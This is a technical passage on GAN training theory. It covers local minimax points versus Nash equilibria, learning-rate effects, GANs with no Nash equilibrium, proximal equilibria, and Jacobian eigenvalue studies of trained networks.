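The necessity argument assumes that there is an equilibrium for training to reach. If that means a Nash equilibrium, there may not be one. In Zhang and colleagues' game, if the player who controls $x$ moves first, they must choose $x = 0$, because otherwise the other player could raise $V$ without limit. The value is then 0. If the player who controls $y$ moves first, their best choice is $y = 0$, and the other player then lowers the value to $-1/4$. If the game had a Nash equilibrium, the value would be the same whoever moved first, so it has none.

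Jin and colleagues argue that the order belongs to the definition of a GAN, in which the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. They therefore replace the local Nash equilibrium with the local minimax point. At such a point $(\theta^*, \psi^*)$,

- $\psi^*$ is a local maximum of $V(\theta^*, \psi)$;
- for every small enough $\varepsilon$, $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the largest value of $V(\theta, \psi)$ over all $\psi$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\psi^*$.

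Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. A stationary point is a strict local minimax point if

$$V_{\psi\psi} \prec 0 \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\theta\theta} - V_{\theta\psi}V_{\psi\psi}^{-1}V_{\psi\theta} \succ 0.$$

The second expression is the generator's curvature after the discriminator has adjusted to the generator. A strict local Nash equilibrium instead requires $V_{\theta\theta} \succ 0$. The equilibria of the scaling example don't satisfy this condition, because $V_{aa} = 0$ there. With the logistic loss, the adjusted curvature at these equilibria is $10/9$, which is the rate at which training converges against an optimal discriminator.

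Whether training finds a local minimax point can depend on the learning rates. Jin and colleagues use the objective $V(x, y) = \sin(x + y)$ to show that local Nash equilibria need not exist. Its second derivatives in $x$ and $y$ are always equal, so at every stationary point both players are at a minimum or both are at a maximum. But every point with $x + y = \pi/2$ is a local minimax point. If the maximising player's learning rate is $\eta$ times the other's, the sum $u = x + y$ follows

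$$\dot u = (\eta - 1)\cos u.$$

When the rates are equal, $u$ never changes, and $x$ and $y$ drift apart forever unless $\cos u = 0$ at the start. Almost every start leads to a local minimax point when $\eta > 1$, and to a point where $V$ has its lowest value, $-1$, when $\eta < 1$.

Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as $\eta$ tends to infinity, the points that pass the Jacobian test are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from points where $V_{\psi\psi}$ is singular. For a fixed $\eta$, a local minimax point may fail the test, and other points may pass it. A game may also have no local minimax points.

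### GANs without a Nash equilibrium

These examples are not GANs. In the realisable case, a GAN always has a Nash equilibrium, which pairs the perfect generator with a constant discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, doubt that this case matters in practice. On a finite dataset, a perfect generator would only reproduce the training examples, and modern architectures restrict the generator in ways that prevent this.

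They then construct GANs with no Nash equilibrium. In one dimension, the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma > 1$, the noise is standard normal, and the generator is $G(z) = az + b$ with $|a| \le 1$. The generator can never spread its samples widely enough. With the logistic loss and an unrestricted discriminator, a short calculation shows what goes wrong. Against a generator with $a \neq 0$, the best discriminator is a quadratic function in which the coefficient of $x^2$ is

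$$\tfrac12\left(\frac1{a^2} - \frac1{\sigma^2}\right) > 0.$$

Scores therefore rise without limit in both directions, and the generator can always do better by moving its samples further out. When $a = 0$, there is no best discriminator. So no generator is a best response to its own best discriminator.

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove similar results for several other losses, some of them in any number of dimensions. However, the Wasserstein versions of this GAN do have a Nash equilibrium if the data are narrower than any distribution the generator can produce, so a mismatch between generator and data does not always rule out an equilibrium.

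Letcher remarks that training may still converge in a GAN without Nash equilibria, because other stationary points may attract it. Farnia and Ozdaglar's own example bears this out. Give the discriminator the form $D(x) = w_2x^2 + w_1x + c$, which includes every best discriminator, and keep $a$ between $-1$ and $1$. The candidate is the widest centred generator, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, with its best discriminator. The gradient holds $a$ at its limit, and $w_2$ and $c$ converge on their own. For $b$ and $w_1$ the Jacobian is

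$$q\begin{pmatrix} 1 - 1/\sigma^2 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z^2}{1 + e^{-D(z)}}\right],$$

and its eigenvalues have real part $-q/(2\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma = 2$ they are about $-0.07 \pm 0.28i$, so training converges locally. The top left entry is positive, which means that the generator would drift away from $b = 0$ if the discriminator stayed fixed. The discriminator's response brings it back.

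### What trained GANs reach

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether trained networks are at a Nash equilibrium. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces: a Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights, WGAN-GP, and a spectrally normalised GAN with the logistic loss. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, the extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six experiments, the loss fell rapidly and the images lost their quality completely.

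However, the test is very sensitive to small distances from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a run of the scaling example stops at $a = 1$ and $w = 0.01$, very close to an equilibrium. If the discriminator is then frozen for 10,000 generator steps of size 0.1, the samples become at least 28 times too wide. The experiments therefore show that the trained generators depend on a discriminator that keeps responding, but not whether training stopped near a Nash equilibrium.

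To allow for this response, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the modified objective

$$V_\lambda(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D}\left[V(G, \tilde D) - \tfrac\lambda2\|\tilde D - D\|^2\right].$$

The discriminator may improve before the generator is evaluated, but it incurs a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows with how much its slopes change at the data. As $\lambda$ tends to infinity, the equilibrium under this penalty becomes the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at $\lambda = 0$ the discriminator can respond optimally. Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing test with $\lambda = 0.1$, approximating the inner maximum with 50 optimiser steps. This time the loss changed little and the images kept their quality.

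Berard and colleagues trained GANs with the alternative generator loss and with WGAN-GP on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. To measure the curvature at the end of training, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian and of each player's own matrix of second derivatives at the parameters that performed best. They used versions of extragradient because plain gradient training was unstable on the mixture and Adam sometimes ended at unstable points.

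In every case the Jacobian had eigenvalues with sizeable imaginary parts, so the rotation seen in small GANs also occurs in larger ones. Most end points appeared to be stable. WGAN-GP on the mixture ended at an unstable point, but its samples were about as good. The generator never reached a minimum of its own loss and always ended at a saddle, where moving in some directions would have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. With the alternative loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator also ended at a saddle.

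Berard and colleagues explain how a saddle can attract training by comparing training to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball starts to roll down one side, but if the saddle turns fast enough, that side slopes upward before the ball can escape. In their example, which has two generator parameters and one discriminator parameter, the discriminator turns the generator's loss surface in this way. The shift $b$ in Farnia and Ozdaglar's GAN stays near zero for a similar reason.

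The evidence is stronger for images than for the mixture. On the mixture with the alternative loss, the generator's eigenvalues lie between roughly $-0.06$ and $0.08$, while the discriminator's reach about 20. Such small eigenvalues of both signs are expected near a realisable equilibrium, as in the scaling example. On CIFAR-10, however, some of the generator's eigenvalues are strongly negative, which is unlikely to be explained by a nearby flat equilibrium. But the gradients on CIFAR-10 were still large in absolute terms, so these networks may have been near a stationary point rather than at one.

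Berard and colleagues conclude that a GAN may not need to reach a Nash equilibrium to produce good samples. If so, the local theorems for realisable GANs do not describe the points that such networks reach, because those theorems assume zero generator curvature. The Jacobian test still applies at any stationary point, but it requires computing the eigenvalues numerically for each trained network.
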